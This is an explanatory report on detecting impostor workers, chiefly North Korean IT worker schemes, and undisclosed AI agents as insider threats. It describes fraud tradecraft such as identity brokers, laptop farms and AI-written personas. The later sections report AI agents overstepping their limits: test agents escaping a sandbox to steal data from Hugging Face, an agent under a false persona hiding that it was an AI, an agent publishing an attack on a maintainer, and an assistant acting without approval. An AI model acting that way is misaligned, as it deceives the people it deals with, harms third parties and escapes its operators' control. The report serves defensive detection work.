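# Detecting Impostor Workers and Undisclosed AI Agents as Insider Threats

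## What an impostor worker is and what counts as an insider threat

An impostor worker is a person or software system that holds a job under a false identity. The best-known cases are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs with Western companies under other people's names and earn money for their government. An autonomous agent (an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with tools and accounts, with little human direction) is also an impostor worker if someone gives it an invented name and passes it off as a member of staff.

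Undisclosed AI work is work that an AI system largely produces without the employer's or client's knowledge. It is distinct from impostor work, though the two overlap in practice. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) warns that these workers use AI to disguise who they are, and that language models help them write convincing profiles in a second language. But an impostor may do the whole job without AI, and many people who use a chatbot without disclosing it are who they say they are.

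Employers increasingly treat impostor workers as a kind of insider threat. *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, does so because the person is already inside, with legitimate credentials and approved tools.

### The official definitions

Most American insider threat programmes start from the definition published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including its people, facilities, information, equipment and networks. Insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, whether through malice, complacency or accident. In *Understanding Insider Risk*, Osterritter (2022) gives nearly the same definition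 for the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied the subject since 2001. He uses "insider risk" more narrowly, to mean the loss an organisation would suffer if that harm occurred.

Both definitions depend on access and the potential for harm. An impostor who writes good code and has stolen nothing is already an insider threat, because the organisation has given access to someone it cannot identify. The definitions cover contractors, vendors and agency staff as well as employees.

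Practitioners often sort insiders by how the harm comes about. A malicious insider intends to cause damage or to profit, for instance by leaking documents, sabotaging equipment or stealing proprietary data. A negligent insider knows the rules and ignores them, for example by putting off security updates. CISA lists honest accidents separately, such as a mistyped address that sends a document to a competitor. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, but somebody else is using their account. CISA's page has no heading for compromised insiders, though its definition covers people who do harm "unwittingly". The label appears in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), where Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says many ransomware campaigns now begin with compromised credentials.

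An impostor normally counts as a malicious insider because the deception is deliberate. Mistaking an impostor's account for a compromised one can mislead an investigation. A compromised account belongs to a real employee whom security staff can phone and who will want the intruder out, but if they phone about an impostor's account, the person who answers will be the impostor or someone the impostor pays.

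Insider-threat programmes developed around a different problem, the trusted employee who turns against the organisation. Osterritter presents a model, adapted from Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, in which a person with certain predispositions comes under stress and begins to behave in worrying ways, the organisation responds clumsily, and the person finally does harm. An impostor skips most of these steps. CERT's standard advice to establish a baseline of normal behaviour also helps less, because there was never an honest period to measure. Organisations therefore have to rely much more on establishing who the worker is.

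Both definitions describe people, so they fit software even less well. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes a similar point in practical terms. It says an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access while it appears to work normally.

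CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new AI material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive, not the technology's wider role in insider incidents. A programme built on that guide alone will have no rules for AI agents. To cover all these cases, an insider threat can be defined as the risk that someone or something with authorised access harms the organisation, intentionally or not.

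### Two questions to ask of any worker

Is the identity true? And has the worker disclosed the AI use? Between them, the answers place almost any case.

Whether a worker is an impostor depends on who does the work, which may not be the person named on the contract. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), impostors pay facilitators to sit interviews, appear on camera and hand over professional networking accounts with years of genuine history. Facilitators are people who lend an identity, face, address or internet connection. Some impostors then subcontract the job itself to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries. Every document in such a case can be authentic even though the employer has never met the person doing the work. A preferred or anglicised name is not a false identity, as long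 as the employer knows whose name it is.

Whether AI use counts as undisclosed depends on what the employer or client has agreed to. Engineers whose company supplies a coding assistant and expects them to use it do not need to disclose that use. An analyst whose client pays for the analyst's own judgement, but who delivers a model's output under their own name, is passing off undisclosed AI work. Where no written rule exists, it may be unclear whether the AI use had to be disclosed, and the employer has little to enforce.

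| | AI use disclosed | AI use not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity true** | An employee who drafts reports with the company's approved AI assistant. *Agent:* a registered agent, with its own credentials and a named human owner. | A real employee who secretly hands most of the job to an AI system. *Agent:* one that runs on that employee's account without the employer's knowledge. |
| **Identity false** | A contractor under a stolen name who says openly that they code with AI. *Agent:* software that uses a registered agent's stolen keys. | An impostor whose work an AI system secretly produces. *Agent:* one that works under an invented persona and passes for a human colleague. |

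Registered agents are easy to identify in principle, but the systems for doing so are still being developed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to help access-control systems distinguish agents from humans and link each agent to specific users, so that someone remains accountable for what it does. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it doesn't cover an agent working under an invented persona, the kind employers would most like to find.

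An AI agent working through an employee's account is harder to classify because its status depends on what the employer knows. If the employer consents, the agent counts as disclosed, but the logs may still show only the employee's name, in which case nobody reading them later can tell which actions the human took. An agent's actions can also be unsafe even when the person behind it is real and well-meaning. In a case that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed from ABC News, a gym customer's AI assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval.

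The least obvious case is an agent that uses stolen keys to pass as a trusted one. Everyone knows it is software, but they are wrong about whose it is. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Because detection tools look for departures from normal behaviour, an intruder using a trusted agent's identity may go unnoticed until something plainly abnormal happens.

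### Which cases belong to security

A false identity is always a security matter, whatever the worker has said about AI. The FBI reports that North Korean workers almost always take data out, since most have orders to record their screens as proof of their daily work. Even one who only wants the salary therefore leaks whatever appears on the screen. Employers can also face penalties without having known who the worker was, because, as Morgan Lewis points out, the United States enforces its North Korea sanctions on a strict liability basis. If a fake employee had access to personal information, the company may also have to notify regulators and the people affected.

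A real employee who secretly delegates work to AI is, by default, a contract or performance problem for the manager and human resources to handle. The employer has grounds to complain if the contract forbids the delegation or the work is poor. It becomes a security matter, and the employee a negligent insider, when the employee pastes confidential material into an outside service or gives an agent a password and lets it act freely on internal systems.

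Being open about identity and AI use does not remove the risk either. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT. His identity was genuine and his department had granted him a temporary exception to use the tool, but the upload was still the kind of everyday, non-malicious exposure that insider-threat programmes exist to reduce.

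Secretly holding several jobs is a borderline case of impostor work, as the case of Soham Parekh illustrates. In July 2025 Suhail Doshi, a co-founder of the software company Mixpanel, wrote on X that Parekh, an engineer in India, was working at three or four startups at once. Nolan (2025), in *An over-employed engineer was caught secretly working for multiple Silicon Valley startups*, collected accounts from several founders, who said that Parekh excelled in interviews but then delivered little and gave excuses that included illness, a flood and a drone strike on his building. Parekh confirmed in a broadcast interview that he had held several jobs at once, which he attributed to dire financial circumstances. His CV listed a master's degree from Georgia Tech, but the university told Fortune that it could find no record of enrolment under his name.

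The founders' accounts of how they found out about Parekh don't mention any security tool. Marcus Lowe, co-founder of the startup Create, saw on Parekh's public GitHub profile that he had contributed code to another San Francisco company. Lowe walked over to its office and learned that Parekh worked there too but was out sick. Arkadiy Telegin of Leaping AI found out when he and another founder compared notes on hiring and realised they were describing the same man.

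Parekh used his own name, and Nolan's account contains no sign that AI did his work or that he took anyone's data. On those facts, this is a case of breach of contract, poor performance and a doubtful CV. It would become a security matter if an engineer in that position took one employer's code to another or let somebody else use the account. But several facts match the warning signs that Morgan Lewis lists for fake remote workers, including an educational history that does not check out and repeated absences from in-person work. A programme designed to catch impostors will also flag people like him, so it needs a way to refer such cases to someone other than the security team.

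### The vocabulary of evidence

An indicator is an observable fact that is more common among impostors than among honest workers. One example is remote desktop software on a company laptop. The FBI names AnyDesk and TeamViewer among the programs that North Korean workers use, but honest employees also use them, for instance to get help from the support desk.

An indicator's usefulness depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears among impostors than among honest workers. If the ratio is close to one, the indicator is nearly useless, however suspicious it looks. For example, many impostors connect from a home address because their facilitators keep the laptops in private houses, but almost everyone else who works remotely also connects from a home address.

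The base rate is the share of the screened population who are impostors. It differs between populations, such as applicants for a remote programming job and long-serving office staff, and an employer can only estimate it because undetected impostors are missing from the count. It is presumably low in most workforces. Mika Aalto of the security training company Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that insider threats are less like needles in haystacks than "needles in boxes of needles", because nearly all the people under observation are authorised users doing their jobs.

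False positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of honest workers whom a check wrongly flags, while precision is the share of flagged workers who are impostors. A check with a very low false positive rate can still flag mostly honest workers if they far outnumber impostors. Judging whether a flagged worker is probably an impostor therefore also requires the base rate, which is the share of all workers who are impostors. A manager who hears only that a check "hardly ever flags honest people" will tend to overlook this and conclude that the person it flagged is probably guilty.

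This is why officials advise against acting on one sign alone. The FBI states that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers, that their traces overlap heavily with those of legitimate remote work, and that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* likewise advises employers to look for several characteristics together. The advice is right, but these checklists do not include how often each sign occurs, so employers cannot tell from them which signs deserve the most weight.

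### The order of the task

In the RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those an organisation takes before it trusts someone, those it takes afterwards, and the governance that supports both. Detection follows roughly the same order. The organisation first learns what schemes people run and how agents go wrong, because it cannot interpret an indicator without knowing what it might indicate. It then checks identity before and during hiring, while refusing access is still easy. Once the worker has a laptop and an account, the organisation can examine device, network and login records, then check the work itself for signs of undisclosed AI. It also has to register the agents it has approved so that it can spot unregistered ones.

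Each of these steps yields mostly weak signals, which the organisation has to combine without accusing many innocent people. It also needs to set limits on monitoring before it starts, because honest workers bear most of the burden. It is ready to respond to a particular suspect only after this work is done. It can then investigate, cut off access where the evidence warrants it, and deal with whatever the worker has already accessed.

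## How the documented fake-worker schemes operate

North Korea runs the best-documented fake-worker scheme. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) traces it to the United Nations sanctions that followed the country's 2006 nuclear test. The government needed foreign currency, so it sent people abroad to work in construction and fishing, and later in software. The software work grew quickly when companies turned to remote work during the pandemic. Many of the workers live in groups of four or five in China or Russia, under supervisors who watch their earnings. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned one such supervisor in October 2026. PSCORE, a South Korean charity that works with refugees, told Gerut that workers who miss their targets face beatings or a forced return home. It also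 said it regards the workers as victims of forced labour as well as fraudsters.

Much of the detail comes from investigators who got inside a working group, or cell. In *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, Nisos, an American investigations company, describes playing along with a suspected operative who had applied for a job there and using the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes a second cell, whose members the researcher tricked into granting access to two Slack workspaces. The FBI knows of dozens of teams that hire facilitators, so these are two cells among many. AI and software companies see a different part of the scheme, because the workers use their products.

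### Who does what in a cell

*People, Process, Personas* describes a cell that Nisos followed, which was organised much like an outsourcing firm. An administrator and a manager sat above team leads, who oversaw up to 22 operatives. Each operative ran one to four personas, and a shared dashboard tracked the cell's performance. The operatives wrote to each other only in English to hide their native language. They also relied on Americans, whom they called "natives", to receive laptops, attend interviews and take drug tests.

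McKenzie's cell split the work further between callers, who speak good English and attend the interviews and client meetings, and developers, who do the technical work. McKenzie followed a new caller who went by Jasmine. She had no technical skills and had never done an interview, yet within days of her arrival the cell gave her a persona and booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Operatives who already had contracts with that client did the technical work.

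This arrangement makes comparing the face at the interview with the face on the weekly call a less reliable check. A manager may see the same caller both times and wrongly conclude that the company knows who writes its code.

### Building the persona

Cells often start from a real person's details, because a background check compares an applicant with existing records. Nisos found that operatives paid brokers $20 to $200 per item for identity details and accounts, and tested whether the details were valid before using them. They usually paired the details with new email and LinkedIn accounts that they controlled. The cell had probably obtained some of its driving licences by deceiving state licensing offices, and the operatives then altered the photographs. They also posed as each other's former employers when a company asked for references.

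Other personas are invented. McKenzie found a shared workbook with places for roughly 1,200 identities in eight countries, all women born between 1995 and 1998. The group had generated birthdays for hundreds of rows that did not yet have names. A separate sheet held the home addresses, bank details and credit scores of three real American women.

AI makes this stage faster and cheaper. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that a North Korean group it calls Jasper Sleet asks AI tools for lists of culturally plausible names and summaries of the skills that job advertisements demand, then tailors each persona to match. The group uses the application Faceswap to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and produce polished headshots. In McKenzie's cell, ChatGPT wrote a persona's whole biography, including a university, a home address and a five-minute spoken introduction for interviews.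 The cell's standard prompt for employment histories excluded American companies, which made the history harder for a North American employer to verify.

Producing personas in bulk also leaves traces. Microsoft found slightly altered versions of the same AI-generated photograph on several personas. The security company Group-IB found an archive of ready-made identity materials that operators may have passed to one another. If operators do hand personas over, the worker can change while the name, CV and photograph stay the same.

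### Applying and interviewing

The cell that Nisos watched applied for jobs in bulk. Nisos (2026) counted at least 166,893 applications, more than 21,645 interviews and at least 76 job offers between December 2024 and September 2025. That is about one interview for every eight applications and one offer for every 285 interviews. Nisos elsewhere puts the conversion from application to offer at 0.35%, but that figure matches offers per interview. The rate per application is about 0.05%, or one offer for every 2,200 applications.

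The low rate should not reassure employers much. An applicant may sit several interviews for one vacancy, so the success rate per vacancy is higher than the rate per interview. Nobody knows how many of the rejections came from suspicion rather than ordinary competition. The 22 operatives still received 76 offers, about 3.5 each, for jobs that paid between $55,000 and $230,000. More than 70% of the roles they pursued were in software engineering, development and data. Technology companies made up 42.6% of the organisations that offered them jobs, followed by consulting, healthcare and financial services firms.

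Each operative averaged 984 interviews in about nine months, or four to five every working day. Nisos says they kept detailed calendars because interviews for different personas overlapped. AI helps them keep up this pace by drafting a CV to match each advertisement. During the video call, it can also display answers on the candidate's screen while the candidate keeps looking towards the interviewer. The operatives practised their accents with training apps, and Microsoft saw Jasper Sleet use voice-changing software in interviews for the same purpose.

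Nisos's own applicant seems to have worked this way. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company concluded an AI tool was feeding the candidate answers. The candidate claimed to live in Florida, so the company confirmed its suspicions by asking about a made-up hurricane there, and the candidate reported minor rain and wind.

People still do much of the work in these schemes. In some of the interviews that Nisos studied, an American attended while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely. The FBI reports that North Korean workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand to as many vacancies as they can, and sometimes to do the interviews. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* warns that proxies now meet employers in person to win their trust. Software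 that detects manipulated video would not flag these proxies.

### The laptop and the facilitator

After the offer, the employer sends a laptop. The fake workers in Nisos' investigation routinely asked for delivery to an address other than their claimed home address. A facilitator receives the laptop and keeps it running, often beside other employers' laptops, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The operative then works on it from abroad, using either remote desktop software or a KVM-over-IP device, which relays the laptop's screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. To the employer, the laptop appears to be on an ordinary home connection in the right country.

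Nisos shipped a laptop rigged for surveillance. Mascellino reports that Nisos investigators saw a closet stacked with machines through the laptop's camera and counted roughly 40 devices on the network, about 20 of them in active use. Several personas worked there for different companies at once.

AI contributes little at this step because it cannot do physical tasks such as signing for a parcel or giving a urine sample, so the schemes rely heavily on facilitators. The FBI (2025) reports that American facilitators have also set up bank accounts for the workers, forwarded some laptops overseas, and helped the workers buy web services, including AI services.

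Cells look for facilitators among people who are short of money. Nisos saw them recruit through Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, with offers of half the salary or $300 for completing a drug test. Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Gerut that the recruiter usually poses as a Japanese developer who wants an American face for his company and offers about $200 a week. Some facilitators don't know whom they are working for. Security Alliance's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* finds that some of the workers do this recruiting themselves alongside technical jobs, and leaves open whether specialist recruiters exist.

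By October 2026, the FBI saw the workers relying more heavily on facilitators, and for a wider range of tasks. It attributes this to better detection by companies, police disruption of existing operations, and the workers' desire to hold more jobs at once. Facilitators now also provide fingerprints and verify fraudulent identities, so a check that requires a physical person may not establish who is doing the work.

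The workers also now maintain more laptop farms, with fewer laptops in each, so they lose fewer jobs if one site is shut down. Raids in Texas in September 2026 fit this pattern. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that officers targeted more than 40 homes and seized 187 laptops and other devices, an average of fewer than five per home. Employers, delivery companies and internet providers are also less likely to notice a house with only a few laptops.

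### Doing the job

Nisos identified three ways the cell got the work done. In the first, an American facilitator posed as the employee and the operative did the work, probably for an equal share of the pay. In the second, the operative did both. In the third, the operative dealt with the employer and passed the work to an outside freelancer, whom the cell called a "bidder".

Operatives increasingly subcontract their work to freelancers. The FBI says the freelancers receive only a fraction of the salary, so the operative can keep the difference and take on another job. Employers sometimes learn about these freelancers when the arrangement collapses. A write-up by the data security company Rubrik (2026) of a podcast with Nisos chief executive Ryan LaSalle describes one employer whose worker vanished, after which a developer in India wrote to demand $10,000 in back pay for building the company's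 entire app.

For workers who do the job themselves, AI appears to matter most after they are hired. The main evidence is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August of that year. The AI company examined accounts on its model Claude that it had linked to North Korean workers through public reporting and private exchanges of threat intelligence. It divided the activity as follows:

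| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| Programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and databases) | 3% |

Anthropic also judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with active employment, so the workers in this sample used Claude much more to keep jobs than to get them. Anthropic doesn't explain how this figure relates to the table, where programming of all kinds accounts for 90%. Some of that programming may have gone into portfolios or hiring tests.

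The workers' requests to AI were often basic. Anthropic gives simulated examples in which workers ask how to use Outlook, what a piece of code means and what a colleague meant by a remark about a picnic. Microsoft similarly describes workers using AI to translate messages, help with replies and keep a persona's tone consistent across channels. Honest employees send many of the same prompts, as Microsoft acknowledges, so a log of AI use would seldom identify an impostor without other evidence.

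AI may also let one person hold more jobs. Anthropic thinks this is likely but doesn't measure it, and the practice doesn't depend on AI alone. Roger Grimes of the security training company KnowBe4 told Gerut about a business that thought it had hired three people but had hired one man with three personas. The man had used the same photograph for all three, with different hair.

As of March 2026, people still ran the fake-worker schemes. Microsoft had seen criminals and state groups experiment with autonomous AI agents, but not at scale. It named unreliability and operational risk as the obstacles. Those obstacles have probably shrunk since, because agents have improved a great deal during 2026.

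### How skilled the workers are

Anthropic concluded that the operators did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Earlier workers had trained for years at elite North Korean universities, which limited how many the government could deploy. Anthropic believes AI has removed that limit. But in the July 2026 alert, several governments say that these workers often have high-level IT skills and that some have built their own automated currency-trading systems.

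The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they describe different groups. Anthropic saw people who used Claude, and those who depend on it most generate the most activity. A strong programmer who rarely uses AI, or who uses another company's model, would hardly show up in its figures. The governments described the whole workforce, and they said its members are "often" skilled, so many may not be.

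Specialisation also explains part of the difference. Jasmine could not program at all, but the developers behind her presumably could. Developers can also have narrow skills. One operative in McKenzie's cell billed for work on Auth0, a widely used login service, while telling his colleagues he had no experience with it.

Anthropic's strongest wording also goes beyond its evidence. In places it writes of "complete dependency", but it inferred this from what people typed and could not watch them work without Claude. Someone who asks how to install an unfamiliar programming language may be competent in another. Anthropic's more cautious phrase elsewhere, "apparent dependency", is easier to defend.

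AI has probably added less skilled workers to a workforce that already included good ones. This agrees with what Grimes told Gerut. Some impostors perform so well that they recommend friends, or themselves under another name, for other jobs, while others hope only to collect a few pay cheques before the company fires them. Executives have sometimes described a North Korean worker as their best employee. Good work is therefore no evidence that a worker is genuine, though poor work may prompt a closer look.

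Anthropic's figures date from August 2025, and models have become much more capable since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) observes that the technical sophistication of a hacking operation no longer reliably shows who is behind it. The quality of a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) probably no longer reliably shows who is behind it either.

### Payment, data theft and extortion

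The salary has to reach North Korea without passing through an account in a North Korean's name. The *Alert* says that the workers often avoid direct deposit and ask for cryptocurrency or a money transfer service. Otherwise they give the employer a third party's bank account details, and the third party keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians it accuses of laundering cryptocurrency earned by the workers. Each handled roughly $3.5 million for a single North Korean shell company, according to Greig.

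The workers keep little of the money. The FBI estimates that the government receives 85–90% of it. A UN panel, whose findings Gerut summarises, reported that the highest earners keep 30% and the lowest earners keep 10%.

Most of the workers seem to be after wages. The cell that Nisos studied focused on earning salaries and avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have exposed it. Deliberate theft and blackmail, as opposed to routine screen recording, become more likely once an employer discovers the workers. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, quotes an FBI warning from January 2025 that workers had extorted companies with stolen data after being discovered. The FBI told Gerut later that year that growing publicity had made the workers more desperate and that they were trying to steal data more often after being dismissed.

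Rubrik reports that some of the operatives Nisos studied responded to attempts to fire them by threatening to publish source code or sell their access to more capable attackers. By October 2026 the FBI had also seen workers threaten physical violence to demand payment. Dismissal is therefore dangerous, and a company needs to prepare for it before confronting anyone.

There is less evidence of what AI adds at this stage. Microsoft says that attackers use AI to summarise stolen files, pick out the most damaging material and draft ransom notes, but the claim is about attackers in general, not IT workers.

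### How large the scheme is

The figures for the whole scheme are estimates, while those for individual cases come from prosecutors. The largest figure is in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026). HR Dive covers a case in which facilitators set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the business look legitimate.

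| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $800 million | Revenue from the schemes in 2024 | Estimate, U.S. Department of the Treasury |
| $250–600 million a year | Revenue from workers who send their earnings to the government | UN panel estimate, in Gerut |
| Hundreds of millions to $1 billion | Money that reached the government in the five years to October 2025 | FBI estimate, in Gerut |
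| $17.1 million | Pay from 311 companies, through one facilitator in Arizona | Indictment, followed by a guilty plea, in Gerut |
| More than $3 million | Pay from about 70 US companies in 17 states | Allegation in a 2026 indictment, in Greig |
| At least $696,000 | Facilitators' own takings, 2021 to October 2024 | Allegation by prosecutors, in HR Dive |

The first and third estimates are hard to reconcile, since $800 million in one year would be most of the FBI's upper estimate for five years. The scheme may have grown, or the agencies may count different things. Employers can rely on little more than the order of magnitude, which is hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

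The court cases give a clearer picture of a single job. In the Arizona case, Christina Chapman helped North Koreans who were using 68 stolen identities. She received about $177,000, roughly 1% of what they earned, and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. The workers' pay averaged about $55,000 per company in that case and about $43,000 in the 2026 indictment. Those sums are at or below the bottom of the salary range that Nisos observed, which suggests that many of the jobs were part-time or ended within a year. Nike, one of the few victims to identify itself, paid its impostor about $75,000 over five months. According to Rubrik, messages in the Discord channel of the cell Nisos observed would report that an operative had landed a dream job and, days later, had lost it.

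Estimates of the number of workers are just as imprecise. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* cites a UN panel's estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 for 2023. Dividing the Treasury's $800 million figure by that range gives between $80,000 and $267,000 per worker. The UN panel reported that each worker has to earn at least $100,000 a year, so the estimates are compatible, although they refer to different years.

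Grimes guessed in 2025 that between 1,000 and 10,000 fake employees worked for companies worldwide. Even if all of them had worked in the United States, they would have made up less than 0.2% of the roughly 6 million technology workers Gerut counts there. But a single cell sent out more than 160,000 job applications, so impostors are probably far more common among applicants for remote programming jobs than among current employees.

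### Impostors from other countries

There is much less evidence on impostors with no link to North Korea. The FBI says that North Korea is the only country to put state resources and national technical talent into this kind of employment fraud, but that statement is about governments. It doesn't indicate how often private individuals pay someone else to sit an interview or secretly pass a remote job to a relative.

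Impostors with no link to North Korea probably attract less attention. Sanctions and nuclear weapons give American agencies a strong reason to pursue North Korean workers, and security companies study the threats their customers ask about. An employer who catches an ordinary proxy can end the contract and tell nobody. Even the victims of North Korean workers mostly stay silent, according to Grimes, who had spoken privately with executives at 50 to 75 of these companies. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that other impostors are rare.

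Subcontracting also blurs the distinction, because the freelancer doing the work is not North Korean and may not know who is collecting the salary. The FBI acknowledges that employers may struggle to detect North Korean involvement in such cases.

Other groups already have the means to do something similar. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people. When a customer wanted a live video call, the studio supplied a gig worker it had recruited. This was consumer fraud, and nobody held a job under a false name. But the studio divided the work much as McKenzie's cell did, with a real person on camera and another person or an AI doing the rest.

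## How autonomous agents become insiders

An autonomous agent becomes an insider when someone gives it access. The access may come from the organisation, an employee, a contractor, or a person who has invented a colleague for the agent to pose as.

| Route | Whose access the agent uses | Who knows about the agent | Evidence at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation deploys it | The organisation's own systems and accounts | The organisation | Documented, including serious incidents |
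| An employee connects it to their account | The employee's | Often only the employee | Documented for private users, simulated for workplaces |
| A contractor uses it to deliver work | The contractor's | Often only the contractor | Heavy AI use documented; an agent working alone is feasible for some projects |
| Someone runs it behind an invented persona | Accounts in the persona's name | Only the operator | Documented in volunteer software projects; no publicly known case in a paid job |

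### Agents that the organisation or its staff let in

One of the most serious incidents so far began with a company's own agents. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The test environment had no internet access, but the agents found a way online. They concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution to their test, and they stole data from its systems over several days. Independent investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part. Around 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a shared board, including 70,000 messages in one week.

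Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. Although the agents attacked Hugging Face from outside, they were insiders at OpenAI, at least under a definition that includes software, because OpenAI had given them access to its research systems and they used that access in ways nobody had approved. OpenAI had reduced the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do the same.

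An employee can give an agent access to company systems without asking anyone. The clearest public example of the risk involves a customer, the gym member whose assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list. Tuquero adds that the assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. An assistant with an employee's mailbox or purchasing rights could similarly exceed its instructions. Published workplace cases are scarce, perhaps partly because the logs would show only the employee's name.

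### Contractors and the Remote Labor Index

People who do contract work with heavy help from AI are well documented. In 2025, for example, Anthropic studied North Korean workers who used Claude this way. It is less clear whether an agent could do such work alone. The best available measure is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most from freelance platforms. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, at a median cost of $200.

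An agent receives the original brief and input files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

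Even at a 41.3% success rate, clients would reject nearly three in five projects. If the agent's chances were the same on every project, it would satisfy five clients in a row just over 1% of the time. A human operator could make those odds much better by bidding only on work the agent does well and discarding bad results before clients see them.

The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with other people, and the agents did not have to find clients, negotiate or attend calls. These omissions make an agent look more employable than it is. But the index also excludes back-end development, which evaluators could not easily judge on a web-based platform, and it deliberately covers work beyond the software, research and writing tasks at which models already did relatively well. The North Korean cells mostly pursue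 software jobs, so the index may underestimate how much of that work an agent can do.

An agent could therefore probably earn money from short, well-specified projects, but it would struggle to keep clients for long without help. It would be a much more convincing contractor if a person won the work, spoke to the client and checked the output. The North Korean cells already divide the work between callers and developers, and an agent could do much of what the developers do.

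### Agents behind invented personas

The best evidence about invented personas comes from open-source software, where strangers can propose code and maintainers know many contributors only by their accounts. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that used the name Kai Gritun. It opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks, and maintainers of major projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, accepted some of its code. The agent did not disclose that it was an AI. It then emailed maintainers to seek paid work and cited the accepted code as proof of its competence.

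A human impostor also needs a work history before applying for a job, and this agent built a real one in two weeks. But no agent is publicly known to have gone on to hold a paid job under a false identity. The known cases all involve people, even where AI does much of the job.

Another agent, MJ Rathbun, did not hide that it was software. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected its code. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that the project was not accepting submissions from AI. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reports that the anonymous operator eventually came forward, described the agent as a social experiment, and said they had supervised it with replies of five to ten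 words. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, based on the agent's public activity and the operator's account, without access to private logs. An employer who discovered a suspicious persona would face the same uncertainty about whether a person or a program had initiated the harm.

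Disclosure rules do not solve the problem. Fedora, a volunteer-supported version of the Linux operating system, already had policies on disclosure, identity verification and human oversight when it had its own incident. LinuxSecurity concluded that such policies "cannot force honesty" or verify that a human reviewed an AI's suggestions.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an agent invented several people, though no one had told it to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. To measure their full capabilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against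 cyber misuse.

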